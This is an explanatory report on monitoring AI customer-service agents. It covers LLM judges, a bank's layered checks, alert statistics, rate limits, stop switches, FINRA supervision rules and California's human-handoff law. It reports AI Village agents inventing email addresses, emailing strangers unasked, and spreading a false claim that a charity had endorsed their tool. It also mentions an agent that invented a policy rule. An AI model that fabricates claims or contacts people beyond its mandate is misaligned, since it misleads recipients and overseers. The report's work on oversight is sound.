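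Judges can outperform people on narrower tasks. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compares a judge based on GPT-4o with human annotators on 522 summaries of customer support cases, using an expert auditor's answers as the reference. The judge did better than the annotators on almost every measure and was about 15 times faster. It checked whether each summary covered the customer's problem, recorded what the agent had promised and matched the conversation. The text contained everything it needed, whereas a judge checking a reply about returns also needs the right policy.

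How closely AI judges agree with people depends on the question. Singh and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 gave scores close to human ones for how efficiently a voice agent used its turns. On safety before irreversible actions, however, human scores in telecom were four to six times the judges' scores. These are averages over sets of conversations, so they don't show which individual errors the judges missed. They are still a good reason not to let a judge alone decide whether such actions were safe.

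### A judge and experts at T-Tech

An LLM judge's flags may not match the errors that matter most to a firm. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) describe an agent at T-Tech that answers customers' questions about a referral programme. They had a GPT-5.5 judge check 500 past conversations and professional quality assessors check live ones. The judge flagged 8.6% of the agent's written answers for unsupported claims, distortions or broken rules. The assessors found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 1.6%), below the firm's limit of 5%.

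The two rates cover different errors in different conversations, so the gap doesn't prove that the judge raised many false alarms. Comparing two versions that T-Tech rejected is more informative. The judge flagged 23.5% of the first version's answers and 13.6% of the second's, but the assessors found critical errors in similar shares of their conversations, 2.8% and 3.1%. A firm that used the judge's flags to choose between these versions could have expected critical errors to be much more common in the first.

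Even the assessors' result depends on what share of critical errors they recognise. If they recognised only 35%, the true rate would be about 2%, and the upper end of the interval would rise from 1.6% to about 4.6%, just under the limit. Professional assessors may well do much better, but a firm that accepts or rejects an agent based on a sample should also measure what share of errors its reviewers catch.

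T-Tech also used human review to prevent later errors. Stoianov and colleagues used assessors' comments on 674 answers to write 14 yes/no checks for mistakes such as leaving out when a bonus would be paid. They kept the ten that applied most often to the agent and penalised those mistakes in training. These penalties, together with one for not addressing the customer's need, reduced the share of answers flagged by the judge from 12.3% to 8.1%.

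### Layered checks at a bank

NatWest's agent for reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments combines several checks. According to *Helping Customers in Distress*, they work at different points:

- *On the customer's message:* filters block attempts to manipulate the agent, requests about its internal processes and messages that are not in English.
- *During the conversation:* a separate model looks for signs that the customer is vulnerable or wants to leave, and directs her to a better channel, such as a specialist team's phone line. Its precision and recall were both above 90% in tests, so at least nine in ten of its handovers were right and it missed fewer than one in ten that were needed.
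- *On the agent's reply:* filters look for harmful or made-up content.
- *In evaluation:* a GPT-4.1 judge gives whole conversations yes/no ratings, which the bank compares with experts' ratings.

The judge agreed with the experts 79% to 92% of the time on content, such as whether the agent followed policy and stated facts correctly. It agreed with them only about 60% of the time on empathy and the customer's frustration. Random yes-or-no answers would match half the time, so these ratings are of little use. The NatWest researchers suggest that people may need to review emotionally sensitive cases.

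A firm with several layers of checks may still have only one chance to catch a particular error. If a calm customer asks an ordinary question and the agent gives her a false deadline, the filters on her message have nothing to block, and the model that checks for vulnerability has nothing to flag. Only the filters on the reply could stop the error before it reaches her.

The test results may also look better than live performance. The bank tested its reply filters on customer messages paired with examples of good and bad responses, so errors were probably far more common than in live conversations. Suppose a filter flags 95% of bad replies and 5% of good ones. If half of the test replies are bad, 95% of its flags are correct. In live use, if 10 of 200 messages an hour were wrong, it would flag an average of 9.5 wrong messages and 9.5 correct ones, so half of its flags would be correct. If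 the agent improved until 1% of its messages were wrong, about one in six of the same filter's flags would be correct.

### Rollbacks in the Sinch survey

Better checks may make a firm's agents look worse, because the firm discovers more of their mistakes. The messaging company Sinch gives this explanation for the survey result in the opening section, that 81% of firms with fully mature safeguards had rolled back or shut down an agent, compared with 74% overall.

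Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026) describes a survey of 2,527 decision-makers at firms with at least 1,000 employees in ten countries. An independent panel company recruited them, and they answered in January 2026. Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) reports that exposure of personal data was the most common reason for a rollback (31%), followed by made-up content or risk to the brand (22%) and a lack of auditability (16%).

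Sinch's results offer some support for the rival explanation that firms with mature safeguards use agents more. In financial services, each step up in the maturity of safeguards doubled a firm's likelihood of being at the most advanced level of deployment. The survey asked whether a firm had *ever* rolled back an agent, so every additional agent and month of use makes a yes more likely. If rollbacks happen independently and at a constant rate, a firm with no better monitoring than average would need only about 23% more use than average to have an 81% chance of at least one rollback instead of 74%.

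The order of events could also be the reverse of what Sinch assumes. A firm that shut down an agent in 2024 might have built strong safeguards in response, and by 2026 it would count as a mature firm with a rollback. Mature firms may also have stricter standards and switch off an agent for a mistake that others would tolerate.

Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) also reports a difference by role, with 77% of technical leaders saying their firm had rolled back an agent, compared with 69% of business leaders. That gap is as large as the one between mature firms and the average.

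In KESQ's *69% of financial institutions have pulled the plug on an AI chatbot*, an article that Sinch produced, the company also says lower rollback rates could be a sign of poor monitoring. But if high rates suggest good monitoring and low rates suggest poor monitoring, no rollback rate could count against Sinch's explanation.

Sinch sells communications infrastructure, and its commercial interest is clearest in its claim that satisfaction with such infrastructure is the best predictor of success with AI agents. The 0.52 correlation it reports is between satisfaction and firms' confidence in their agents. Sinch also found that 75% of confident firms had rolled back an agent, almost the same as the overall 74%, so we can learn little from the correlation about how to prevent failures.

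A survey could better test Sinch's explanation by asking firms how long each error continued before they found it and how many messages their agents sent. If Sinch is right, firms with mature safeguards should find errors sooner but still report more rollbacks than other firms whose agents sent the same number of messages.

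## Alerts on unusual volume or content

Reviewers and LLM judges look for errors by reading messages. A monitor can also count how many emails an agent sends in an hour or how many refunds it promises, and raise an alert when the count is unusual. In late 2025, agents in a public experiment called the AI Village tried to email several hundred strangers. A count of new addresses would have revealed this on the first day, although it would not have shown that many of the emails contained false statements.

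### The AI Village emails

Sage, a non-profit, runs the AI Village to see what AI agents do when they have a lot of freedom. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Gmail account, and the agents discuss their work in a group chat. The agents emailed charities, journalists and programmers who were not customers and had not asked to hear from them.

Four of Anthropic's Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, according to the project's own report, *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky, November 21, 2025). Tekofsky writes that "the majority" contained errors or inventions but gives no exact share. Only a few dozen emails reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. The report seems to have said originally that the agents "sent" all 300, since Willison (2025) quotes it that way in *How Rob Pike got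 spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*.

The project's website accounts for fewer emails. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) counts 60 to 70 or more by October 30, and its *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle* counts 120 to 150 in a second campaign, for a total of roughly 180 to 220. An AI model wrote these summaries, and the website warns that they might contain inaccuracies, so Tekofsky's figure is probably more reliable.

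The best-documented false claim began when the charity Heifer International politely declined an online tool the agents had built to help people find out which benefits they can claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had nevertheless "validated" the tool. The claim grew over dozens of emails until Claude Opus 4.1 was writing that Heifer was deploying the tool globally, even though Opus 4.1's own notes recorded the refusal. In the second campaign, most of the agents wrote accurately at first and started making things up after five to ten emails.

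Tekofsky does not say who first noticed the false claims, or when. Staff found them after the agents had written the emails, and compared them with Heifer's replies and the agents' notes. The agents' written reasoning contained no plan to deceive anyone. Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the project later reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent stated an intention to make something up and then did so. A monitor searching for such intentions would probably have missed the Heifer claim.

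Sage did not tell the agents to stop emailing strangers until December 26, 59 days after the first campaign began. By then it had given them a new goal, to do "random acts of kindness". On December 22 two agents sent 35 thank-you emails between them, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 found the address of Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, and thanked him for his work. About four hours later Pike took a screenshot of the email, which he posted with a furious complaint. The programmers Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum complained too.

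Adam Binksmith, who co-created the AI Village, then changed the agents' instructions to forbid unsolicited email. He told Willison that Sage should probably have done this during the first campaign. Sage has since added an approval step. According to the AI Village FAQ, an agent must submit the recipient and content of any message to a stranger, and staff approve it only if it would be of substantial value to the recipient. If staff refuse, the software only instructs the agent not to send the message, so the restriction depends on the agent complying, as with OpenClaw.

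### What an alert would have caught

If Sage had set an alert for the tenth new outside address in a day, it would have fired on October 28, more than three weeks before Tekofsky's report. The agents contacted more than 50 organisations that day. The AI Village ran for about four hours a day at the time, so if the agents spread 50 emails evenly over the session, the alert would have fired in less than an hour.

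But Heifer's refusal arrived the next day, so the October 28 emails could not have misrepresented it. A reviewer who responded to the alert by reading the first ten emails might have found them accurate and let the campaign continue. To catch the false claims, the reviewer would have needed to read more emails on October 29 or rely on a second alert for new claims that appear in many emails.

Failed deliveries would have been another early clue. Three emails bounced on October 28, and six of 29 bounced in part of the second campaign. These numbers are hard to reconcile with Tekofsky's statement that most of the addresses were invented. The agents may have overlooked some bounce notices, or counted an email as delivered when no notice came, so a monitor should take its count from the mail server rather than from the agent's report.

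In December the same alert would have fired on the first day, three days before the email to Pike, but it might not have changed anything. Staff had just asked the agents to be kind to a variety of people, so they would have expected some emails. Binksmith also wrote that people reacted more negatively than Sage had predicted. Sage's staff normally avoid intervening because they want to see what the agents do. A firm has no such reason to wait, but it could easily dismiss an alert about many emails if it had launched a large email campaign.

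### Signals a firm can watch

The table lists eight signals and when each could first appear. It uses the running example of an agent that sends 200 messages an hour, ten of them wrong. The times for complaints come from real cases, and the other times are estimates.

| Signal | When it can appear after the first error | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients per message, or new recipients | At once, before the message leaves | False statements to the right person |
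| Claims absent from the policy text | At once, if a program checks every message | Claims that an outdated policy page supports |
| Failed deliveries | Within minutes | Errors sent to working addresses |
| Sends per hour | Within minutes of a large jump | Errors at normal volume, such as Cursor's one-device rule |
| Near-identical new sentences | After about 24 minutes for five copies | Errors with different wording each time |
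| Refunds promised | After two or three hours, in the example below | Refunds wrongly refused |
| Repeat contacts | Hours to days | Customers who believe the wrong answer |
| Complaints | Four hours for Pike, about three months at Air Canada | Customers who leave without complaining |

The immediate signals come from a message's content or address list, and they suit an approval gate as well as an alert. The slower signals come from what customers do. They can reveal errors that a check against the firm's own records would miss because the message matches those records.

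To detect unusual new sentences, a program stores the sentences the agent has sent in the past month, compares each outgoing sentence with them, and raises an alert when a previously unseen one appears several times in a day. If all ten wrong messages an hour contain the same new sentence, one goes out every six minutes and the fifth leaves 24 minutes after the first. Language models often reword what they say, so the program should compare facts, such as "returns" and "60 days", instead of exact text. A real change of policy would set off the same alert. The firm could prevent this by entering the new wording in advance, which would also give someone a reason to check it.

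Signs of anger are of limited use for alerts. Alibaba's emotion monitor tended to raise its alerts late in the chat, and a customer who has received a generous but false promise isn't angry.

Each extra signal adds false alarms. If eight independent signals each raise one false alarm every eight days on average, staff get an average of one a day. That may be acceptable if the alert includes the messages that caused it, so that someone can dismiss it in a minute or two. Dismissing it takes much longer if the alert gives only a number and staff have to search for the cause.

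### The cumulative-sum test

Most counts vary randomly from hour to hour, so a monitor needs a rule for deciding when a rise is real. The simplest is to raise an alarm when one hour's count passes a limit. As the statistician Bourazas explains in lecture slides on process control, this works for large, sudden changes but doesn't use recent earlier counts. A small change that persists is easier to detect if the monitor adds up the evidence from successive hours.

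E. S. Page introduced a test that does this in 1954, in *Continuous inspection schemes*. Let *x* be the count in the latest period and *k* the level the firm tolerates. The monitor keeps a running total *S*:

new *S* = the larger of 0 and (old *S* + *x* − *k*)

The alarm fires when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. Without the reset at zero, a long quiet spell would push *S* far below zero, and a real fault would have to cancel that out before the alarm could fire.

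Suppose an agent normally promises an average of two refunds an hour. At the start of hour 7, someone edits its instructions by mistake, and the average rises to five. The firm tolerates three an hour.

| Hour | Refunds promised | Excess over 3 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | +1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 (fault begins) | 5 | +2 | 2 |
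| 8 | 4 | +1 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | +2 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | +2 | 7 |

With a threshold of 5, the alarm fires at the end of hour 9, three hours after the fault began. With a threshold of 3, it fires an hour sooner, but it also fires in hour 3, when nothing is wrong. A rule based on single hours would work poorly here because the highest hourly count is five both before and after the fault began.

One short series could be a fluke, so the next table gives long-run averages. These are calculated assuming that refund promises occur randomly and independently. The table also includes a single-hour rule for comparison.

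| Rule | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after the fault begins |
|---|---|---|
| Running total reaches 3 | 37 hours | 2.1 hours |
| Running total reaches 5 | 188 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Seven or more refunds in one hour | 221 hours | 4.2 hours |

Lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 shortens the delay by one hour but raises the number of false alarms over 30 days from about four to about 19. If each takes 20 minutes to investigate and costs $10, the 15 extra alarms cost $150. If there is one real fault a month, the earlier alert prevents about three wrong promises. The lower threshold is then worthwhile only if a wrongly promised refund costs the firm more than about $50.

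The test is sensitive to mistakes about what is normal. If the true average is 2.5 refunds an hour and the firm thinks it is two, the threshold of 5 gives a false alarm every 40 hours instead of every 188. A firm that sets *k* from a quiet week in spring could get many false alarms in January, when people return Christmas presents. It can reduce this problem by comparing each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks, or by counting refunds per 100 conversations.

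The choice of *k* also determines which faults the monitor detects quickly. According to Bourazas, the cumulative-sum test has optimal properties for a change of a particular size, so the firm has to decide what size of fault it most wants to catch. For smaller faults, it could run a second total with a lower *k* and a higher threshold, but this would cause more false alarms.

### Google's error-budget alerts

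Google bases its alerts on a service's *error budget*, the number of errors it may make in a month. Suppose a firm allows 1% of messages to be wrong over 30 days. An agent that sends 200 messages an hour sends 144,000 in that period, so its budget is 1,440 wrong messages. The *burn rate* is the actual share of wrong messages divided by the allowed share. At a burn rate of 1 the budget lasts 30 days, and at 5 it lasts six days.

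As starting points, Google suggests calling an engineer when a service uses 2% of its budget in one hour or 5% in six hours, and opening a ticket for the next working day when it uses 10% in three days. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts*, a guide to monitoring software, gives the formula that turns these into burn rates:

burn-rate threshold = hours in the month × share of budget used / hours in the window

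For the one-hour rule, this is 720 × 2% / 1, or 14.4. The six-hour rule has a threshold of 6 and the three-day rule has a threshold of 1. If no messages were wrong before the fault, the time until a rule fires is:

time to fire = window × burn-rate threshold × allowed share / actual share

| Share of messages wrong | First rule to fire | Time to fire | Wrong messages by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | One-hour | 9 minutes | 29 |
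| 20% | One-hour | 43 minutes | 29 |
| 8% | Six-hour | 4.5 hours | 72 |
| 5% | Three-day | 14.4 hours | 144 |
| 2% | Three-day | 36 hours | 144 |

At 5%, the running example, the one-hour and six-hour rules never fire, because they need averages above 14.4% and 6%. The firm has to wait 14.4 hours for the three-day rule to fire, and then for someone to open the ticket. If the fault begins at 9:00 a.m., the rule fires at 11:24 p.m. Someone who reads the ticket at 9:00 the next morning learns of the fault after the agent has sent 240 wrong messages.

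Google adds a second, shorter window to each rule. The one-hour rule, for example, fires only if the burn rate is also above 14.4 over the past five minutes. This hardly delays the alert, and the alert ends about five minutes after the errors stop, rather than up to an hour later. A firm that has repaired its agent can therefore see quickly whether the repair worked.

All of this requires someone or something to label messages right or wrong, because a message with a false return deadline doesn't register as a failed request. An LLM judge can supply the labels, but its mistakes distort the count. If it flags 5% of correct messages, even a perfect agent appears to have a burn rate of 5, and the three-day rule would fire continuously. The firm would need to correct the count for the judge's known errors before comparing it with the budget.

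Labels from human reviewers are more reliable but too few for the one-hour rule. A 2% sample gives four messages an hour. One wrong message among them makes the hourly share 25%, well over 14.4%. If the agent is wrong exactly 1% of the time, as the firm allows, the rule would call an engineer unnecessarily about once every 25 hours.

Small agents have the same problem even when every message has a label. Google suggests combining services that share a likely cause of failure, so a firm might count its chat and email agents together if both use the same policy pages. Google also suggests artificial traffic, which seems particularly suitable for customer service. A program could ask the agent every ten minutes how long a customer has to return headphones, and compare the answer with the current policy. If the returns page went out of date, the firm would know within ten minutes, even at night.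 The program would catch wrong answers only to the questions someone thought to include. The firm should keep these answers out of its main count, because many correct test answers could hide wrong answers to real customers.

With good labels, the cumulative-sum test would find the 5% fault much sooner than Google's rules. If the firm counted wrong messages each hour, tolerated five and set the threshold at 5, the alarm would fire on average after about 1.6 hours, or 16 wrong messages instead of 144. Even if 1% of messages were normally wrong, false alarms would come less than once in four months. These figures assume perfect labels as soon as each message goes out, which no firm has. But much of the difference comes from the aim of each method. Google's rules are designed to protect a monthly error allowance, so they allow errors that will not use it up soon. That makes sense for a web page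 that fails to load, since the user can try again, but a customer who has received the wrong deadline doesn't know that she needs to.

### Rate limits and stop switches

An alert has no effect until somebody responds, whereas a *rate limit* works even when nobody is on duty. A rate limit is a maximum that the sending software enforces automatically, such as 300 messages an hour, ten new recipients a day or $500 in refunds. It needs no labeled data.

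Rate limits help most with bulk messages. If an agent tries to send a wrong announcement to 10,000 customers and the limit is 300 an hour, someone who notices within the first hour can keep it from reaching 9,700 of them. For ordinary replies, the limit has to be above normal traffic, so it doesn't stop errors sent at normal volume. A limit also still lets some unwanted messages through. A limit of ten new addresses a day for the whole AI Village would have stopped 25 of the 35 thank-you emails that the two agents sent on December 22. It might not have stopped the email to Pike, which was only the third that Opus sent on Christmas Day.

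When an agent reaches its limit, the software should hold the remaining messages rather than delete them, and alert someone. The cause may be innocent. For example, if a courier goes on strike, hundreds of customers will ask where their parcels are, and the limit could leave them without an answer.

A *stop switch* prevents an agent from sending messages, either altogether or on one topic. Yue's trouble with OpenClaw suggests that the switch should work even if the agent ignores instructions. Sage relied on an instruction in December, and the agents obeyed it. Willison at first thought Sage should have disabled the agents' accounts, but then pointed out that agents with unrestricted use of a computer could open a free email account elsewhere. Few customer service agents need that much access.

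Everyone who receives alerts should be able to use the switch. If only one manager can, and it takes an hour to reach her, the agent in the running example sends ten more wrong messages. Restarting is less urgent, so the firm can reserve it for whoever is responsible for the agent. Before restarting the agent, that person should find the cause and check the held messages, since some may contain the same error.

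Staff will hesitate to use a switch that causes trouble every time an alert is false. Suppose it takes 30 minutes to investigate the rise in refund promises. Stopping the whole agent for that time delays 100 messages, which costs the firm $50 if each delay costs 50 cents in goodwill. If the fault is real, the stop prevents an average of 1.5 wrong promises, which saves $90 at $60 each. Stopping the whole agent is worthwhile only if the chance of a real fault is above 56%, but with one real fault a month and the threshold of 5, only about one alert in five is real.

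Holding only the messages that promise refunds is much cheaper. A normal half-hour has about one such message, so a false alarm costs 50 cents, and the hold saves money if more than about one alarm in 180 is real. Software could start this hold automatically, even at the lower threshold, but only if the firm has built the switch for each topic in advance.

Stopping all agent replies still makes sense when the error could be anywhere, for example after a change of model. The firm then needs another way to answer customers. At five minutes a reply, answering 200 messages an hour would take about 17 people, and a firm that uses agents to save labour is unlikely to have that many to spare. It could return to the previous model if that one worked well, or send customers a fixed notice that a reply will take longer than usual.

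## Rules on when a person must review or respond

Most firms decide for themselves when a person reviews an agent's messages. But US broker-dealers, which buy and sell securities for customers, must have a manager approve some messages before sending them. From January 2027, large companies with customers in California will have to try to connect customers to a person soon after they ask for one.

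### More than 25 recipients

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US broker-dealers, sorts messages mainly by how many people receive them. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* defines a written message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days as a *retail communication*, and one that reaches 25 or fewer as *correspondence*. A *principal*, a manager registered with FINRA to supervise, must generally approve a retail communication before the firm uses it.

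FINRA's *3110. Supervision* allows firms to review correspondence after sending it and to decide how much to read according to risk. A firm that doesn't read all correspondence before sending it must train its staff in its procedures and check that they follow them. For each review, the firm must record who read which message, when, and what it did about any significant problem. Under the rule, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review", but even a complete record can't prove that the reviewer thought about what she read.

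The choice between an approval gate and sampling therefore depends largely on the number of recipients. This makes sense for messages that people write. A mistake in a mailing can reach 10,000 customers at once, and reading the text once, at the earlier estimate of 50 cents, covers every copy. Reading 10,000 different letters would cost $5,000, and each reading would protect only one customer.

Content matters too, because the approval requirement has exceptions:

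| Message | Retail investors reached in 30 days | Principal's role |
|---|---|---|
| Email that recommends a fund | 1 | Review can follow sending |
| The same email | 26 | Approval before use |
| Notice that the website will close for maintenance | 10,000 | Review can follow sending, because the notice promotes nothing |
| Post in an interactive online forum | Any number | Review can follow sending |

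### One error in thousands of replies

Suppose a broker's agent answers questions about moving a retirement account and quotes the wrong exit fee because it relies on an outdated page. It misleads ten customers an hour, in slightly different words each time. Each reply looks like correspondence because it goes to one person, but together the replies do as much harm as a mass mailing that no principal approved.

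FINRA says that chatbot messages may fall into any of its communication categories, depending on their nature and how many people receive them. The law firm RumbergerKirk, in *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks*, reads this to mean that a single exchange is probably correspondence, while a standard answer given to more than 25 investors a month is probably a retail communication. FINRA similarly treats a sales script as a retail communication if a representative uses it with more than 25 retail investors. But a language model can word the same answer in many different ways, and it isn't clear when those versions count as one communication.

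The legal threshold would suit AI agents better if it counted customers who receive the same claim, rather than the same message. If an agent told ten customers an hour the same wrong fee, it would reach the 26th customer, and so the threshold, two and a half hours after the first. Software could then hold further replies containing the claim until a principal approves it. But a firm using the previous section's alert for new sentences would find the repetition after five copies, or 24 minutes, so the legal threshold is a poor one to copy.

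Better still, a principal could approve the fee page and the standard answers before the agent uses them. One approval would cover thousands of messages, as it does for a mailing. This would help with errors that come from a bad source, but not with a rule the agent invents, such as the one Cursor's agent made up.

Even if claims were counted, a person might not have to review the fee reply before it is sent. If the reply neither recommends an investment nor promotes a service, the exception for non-promotional messages applies, however many people receive it. Much of customer service consists of such answers about fees, deadlines and account balances. The firm must still not send false answers, but it can review only a sample. With the 2% sample and 35% sensitivity used earlier, about 143 customers on average would receive the wrong fee before a reviewer caught the error.

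### FINRA's guidance on chatbots and agents

FINRA holds firms responsible for their messages whether a person or an AI system wrote them. It also does not let firms correct a message that is false on its face by adding a link, much as the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument about its linked page.

FINRA's oversight report for 2026, released in December 2025, is its first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA's *GenAI*, the report's chapter on generative AI, warns that agents may act "without human validation and approval" or exceed their authority, and that their many steps can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where to put a person "in the loop", how to track what agents do and how to restrict them, but it doesn't specify which messages a person should approve.

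FINRA suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people regularly check outputs for errors. A separate FINRA chapter, *Communications with the Public*, tells firms to supervise chatbot messages and keep the chat sessions. It also reports that some firms had reviewed electronic messages without choosing adequate samples or searching for suitable keywords, and that others had not reviewed messages in every language they used with customers. If a firm's reviewers read only English, they could miss an error that an agent repeats in Spanish for months.

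Firms can use software for some of this work. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) advises firms that use generative AI, for example to review correspondence, to address the model's reliability and accuracy in their procedures. A firm that uses an LLM judge without testing it against human reviewers is probably not following this advice.

In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert reports that firms are beginning to explore conversational agents that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Ruppert says these observations create no new requirements. A broker that uses such an agent still has to work out for itself how rules about letters and advertisements apply.

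### A proposal to end mandatory approval

FINRA may soon stop using a fixed threshold of 25 recipients to determine which messages need prior approval. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), published on July 9, proposes that each firm decide which kinds of retail communication need a principal's approval before use. The notice requested comments by September 11 and does not itself change the rule.

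Firms would have to write procedures based on risk. The proposal lists eight factors to consider, including the product's complexity, the qualifications of whoever prepared the message, and whether it contains a recommendation. A firm that didn't approve every message in advance would need training and surveillance, as it already does for correspondence.

FINRA argues that the current rule is hard to apply to AI because the required supervision depends on who receives a message and what it promotes. The speed and volume of AI messages make the rule even harder to apply. Sean Mannello, who reviews such communications, supports the change because the current rule often requires the same review for messages with very different risks.

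An older objection to flexible review is that firms will use it to supervise less. When FINRA proposed similar principles for transactions and correspondence, it recorded that two commenters expected weaker supervision. The inadequate samples in the 2026 oversight report give this concern some support. FINRA replies that its content standards would stay the same and firms would remain fully responsible for meeting them.

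The flexible approach could work at least as well, since a reviewer who reads a well-chosen tenth of messages may catch as many errors as one who rushes through all of them. However, the eight factors do not include the number of customers who could receive the same error. A firm may add its own factors, and a firm that uses an agent should add this one.

FINRA's figures show that human approval misses some noncompliant communications. From 2023 to 2025, its staff reviewed 172,898 retail communications that firms had filed after first use, and found 10% noncompliant. A principal has to approve each communication before the firm files it, so principals had presumably approved roughly 17,000 noncompliant ones. These figures can't be used to calculate the share of noncompliant drafts that principals catch, because nobody counted the ones they stopped. Some of the faults may also have been missing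 disclosures rather than false statements.

The same notice would also relax a requirement to file material with FINRA before use. A firm that publishes its own performance rankings of certain investment funds must now file them at least ten business days before use and make any changes FINRA requires before publishing. In 2025, reviews before use took 17 business days on average. Under the proposal, the firm could publish at once and file within ten business days. Reviews after use took 15 business days on average, so a misleading ranking could stay in use for about five weeks before FINRA's staff responded.

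FINRA acknowledges that investors could act on misleading information in that time, but considers the risk low, partly because 13% of these rankings were noncompliant, compared with 24% of everything firms filed before use. That comparison makes the rankings look safer than they are, because new firms produced 889 of the roughly 1,080 noncompliant filings behind the 24% (assuming FINRA counted each filing in only one group). The rankings' 13% is slightly higher than the 10% for material filed after use. Still, the present rule delays all the rankings by more than three weeks to catch the roughly one in eight that are noncompliant, and some of those may have only minor faults.

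### California's 15 minutes

California's law is about customers who need help after an agent has answered them. The governor signed it on September 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). It covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual national revenue when they serve people whose account address is in California. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the text.

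During regular business hours, a covered business must offer a simple way to ask for a person wherever it provides customer service. It must then make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

- connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes;
- give her a specific appointment, within one business day, at which a person will call or connect with her.

After connecting a customer, the business must try not to keep her waiting more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. The business may not present a chatbot as human, and must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable customer would probably be misled.

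The law has broad exceptions. The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail, so it would not have helped the Cursor and Who Gives A Crap customers, who both wrote by email. The law also excludes services with a free option, which probably leaves out Facebook users such as Bennett, who spent days asking Meta's agent for a person. It exempts hospitals' healthcare communications, consumer reporting agencies, and certain telephone and water services. A business does not break the law if an emergency or an unforeseen event beyond its control prevents it from complying.

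Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law does not specify how to count violations. If each ignored request counted separately, 100 of them could bring $995,000 in penalties, only about 0.2% of the smallest covered firm's revenue. A firm that adopts "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance meets the good-faith test, so an occasional long wait should not lead to a penalty.

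### Cost, delay and the compromise

*Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces Right to Human Customer Service Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026) argues that people who need help with housing, utilities or health care may suffer serious consequences if they can't reach a person. Zbur first proposed a limit of five minutes. According to GovTech, lobbyists at one point asked for an hour before he compromised.

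CalChamber (2026), a business group, objected that the early version covered free services and that its rules on location and opening hours were unclear. The final law partly addresses these objections by excluding free services and using the customer's account address. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the five-minute limit too rigid.

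A fixed limit on waiting time can be expensive to meet when requests suddenly rise. Suppose 20 customers an hour ask for a person and each call takes ten minutes. Four workers can handle 24 calls an hour. If a fault doubles the requests to 40, the queue grows by 16 an hour. Even if the queue starts empty, after about 23 minutes new callers will wait more than 15 minutes. To prevent this, the firm would need at least three more workers, who would have little to do on an ordinary day.

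Appointments make the limit workable. The four workers have time for four extra calls an hour on a normal day, or 40 in ten hours. They could return all the postponed calls the next day if the rise lasted no more than two and a half hours. A longer rise would require extra staff or a faster repair of the fault.

But appointments also delay detection. If the first misled customer who asks for a person reaches one in 15 minutes, an agent that sends ten wrong messages an hour will have misled two or three more people by then. If she gets an appointment at the same time the next day, it will have misled 240 more. If she asks on Friday and gets a call on Monday, the number could be 720. A firm that offers appointments should ask customers what the problem is when they book, and have someone read the answers the same day.

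### Staff who fix the problem but don't report it

A customer's conversation with a person helps detect an agent's error sooner only if that person recognises the error and tells someone who can stop it. The California law does not require either step. A helpful worker might waive the wrong fee, apologise and close the case, and the agent would quote the same fee to the next customer.

Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps gives *p*, the chance that a misled customer's complaint works. The average number of customers misled is again 1/*p*. The percentages are illustrative.

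| Misled customers who reach a person | Errors staff recognise | Recognised errors staff report | Average number misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 50% | 50% | 100 |
| 8% | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| 8% | 50% | 100% | 25 |
| 8% | 50% | 0% | No limit |

Doubling access halves the number of customers misled, and so does persuading staff to report everything they recognise. If staff report nothing, better access has no effect on detection. The figures don't include the time customers take to discover that they were misled.

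Reporting has to be quick, or busy staff won't do it. A firm could add a button labelled "our agent told the customer this" that copies the conversation to whoever can stop the agent. The firm should also count reporting as part of the worker's job. If managers reward staff only for short calls, a worker has a reason not to spend two minutes on a report that helps other people's customers.

FINRA's rules go further by requiring firms to have procedures to capture, acknowledge and respond to all written customer complaints, and to look for complaints in incoming correspondence. A broker therefore can't simply leave a complaint in an agent's chat history. But this provision covers written complaints, so if a customer mentions the wrong fee only by telephone, there might be no record of it. A firm that responds to one customer also won't necessarily look for others with the same problem.

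### What a firm may owe once it knows

A firm's clearest duty after it discovers an error is to stop repeating it. FINRA bans false and misleading statements in general, and it separately forbids a broker to distribute a message that the broker "knows or has reason to know" contains an untrue statement of a material fact. A firm can have reason to know of an error before anyone has confirmed it. If a customer sends a screenshot of the agent quoting the wrong exit fee, the broker would be unwise to let the agent keep quoting that fee while the complaint waits in a queue. Holding the agent's replies about exit fees would limit the legal risk with little disruption.

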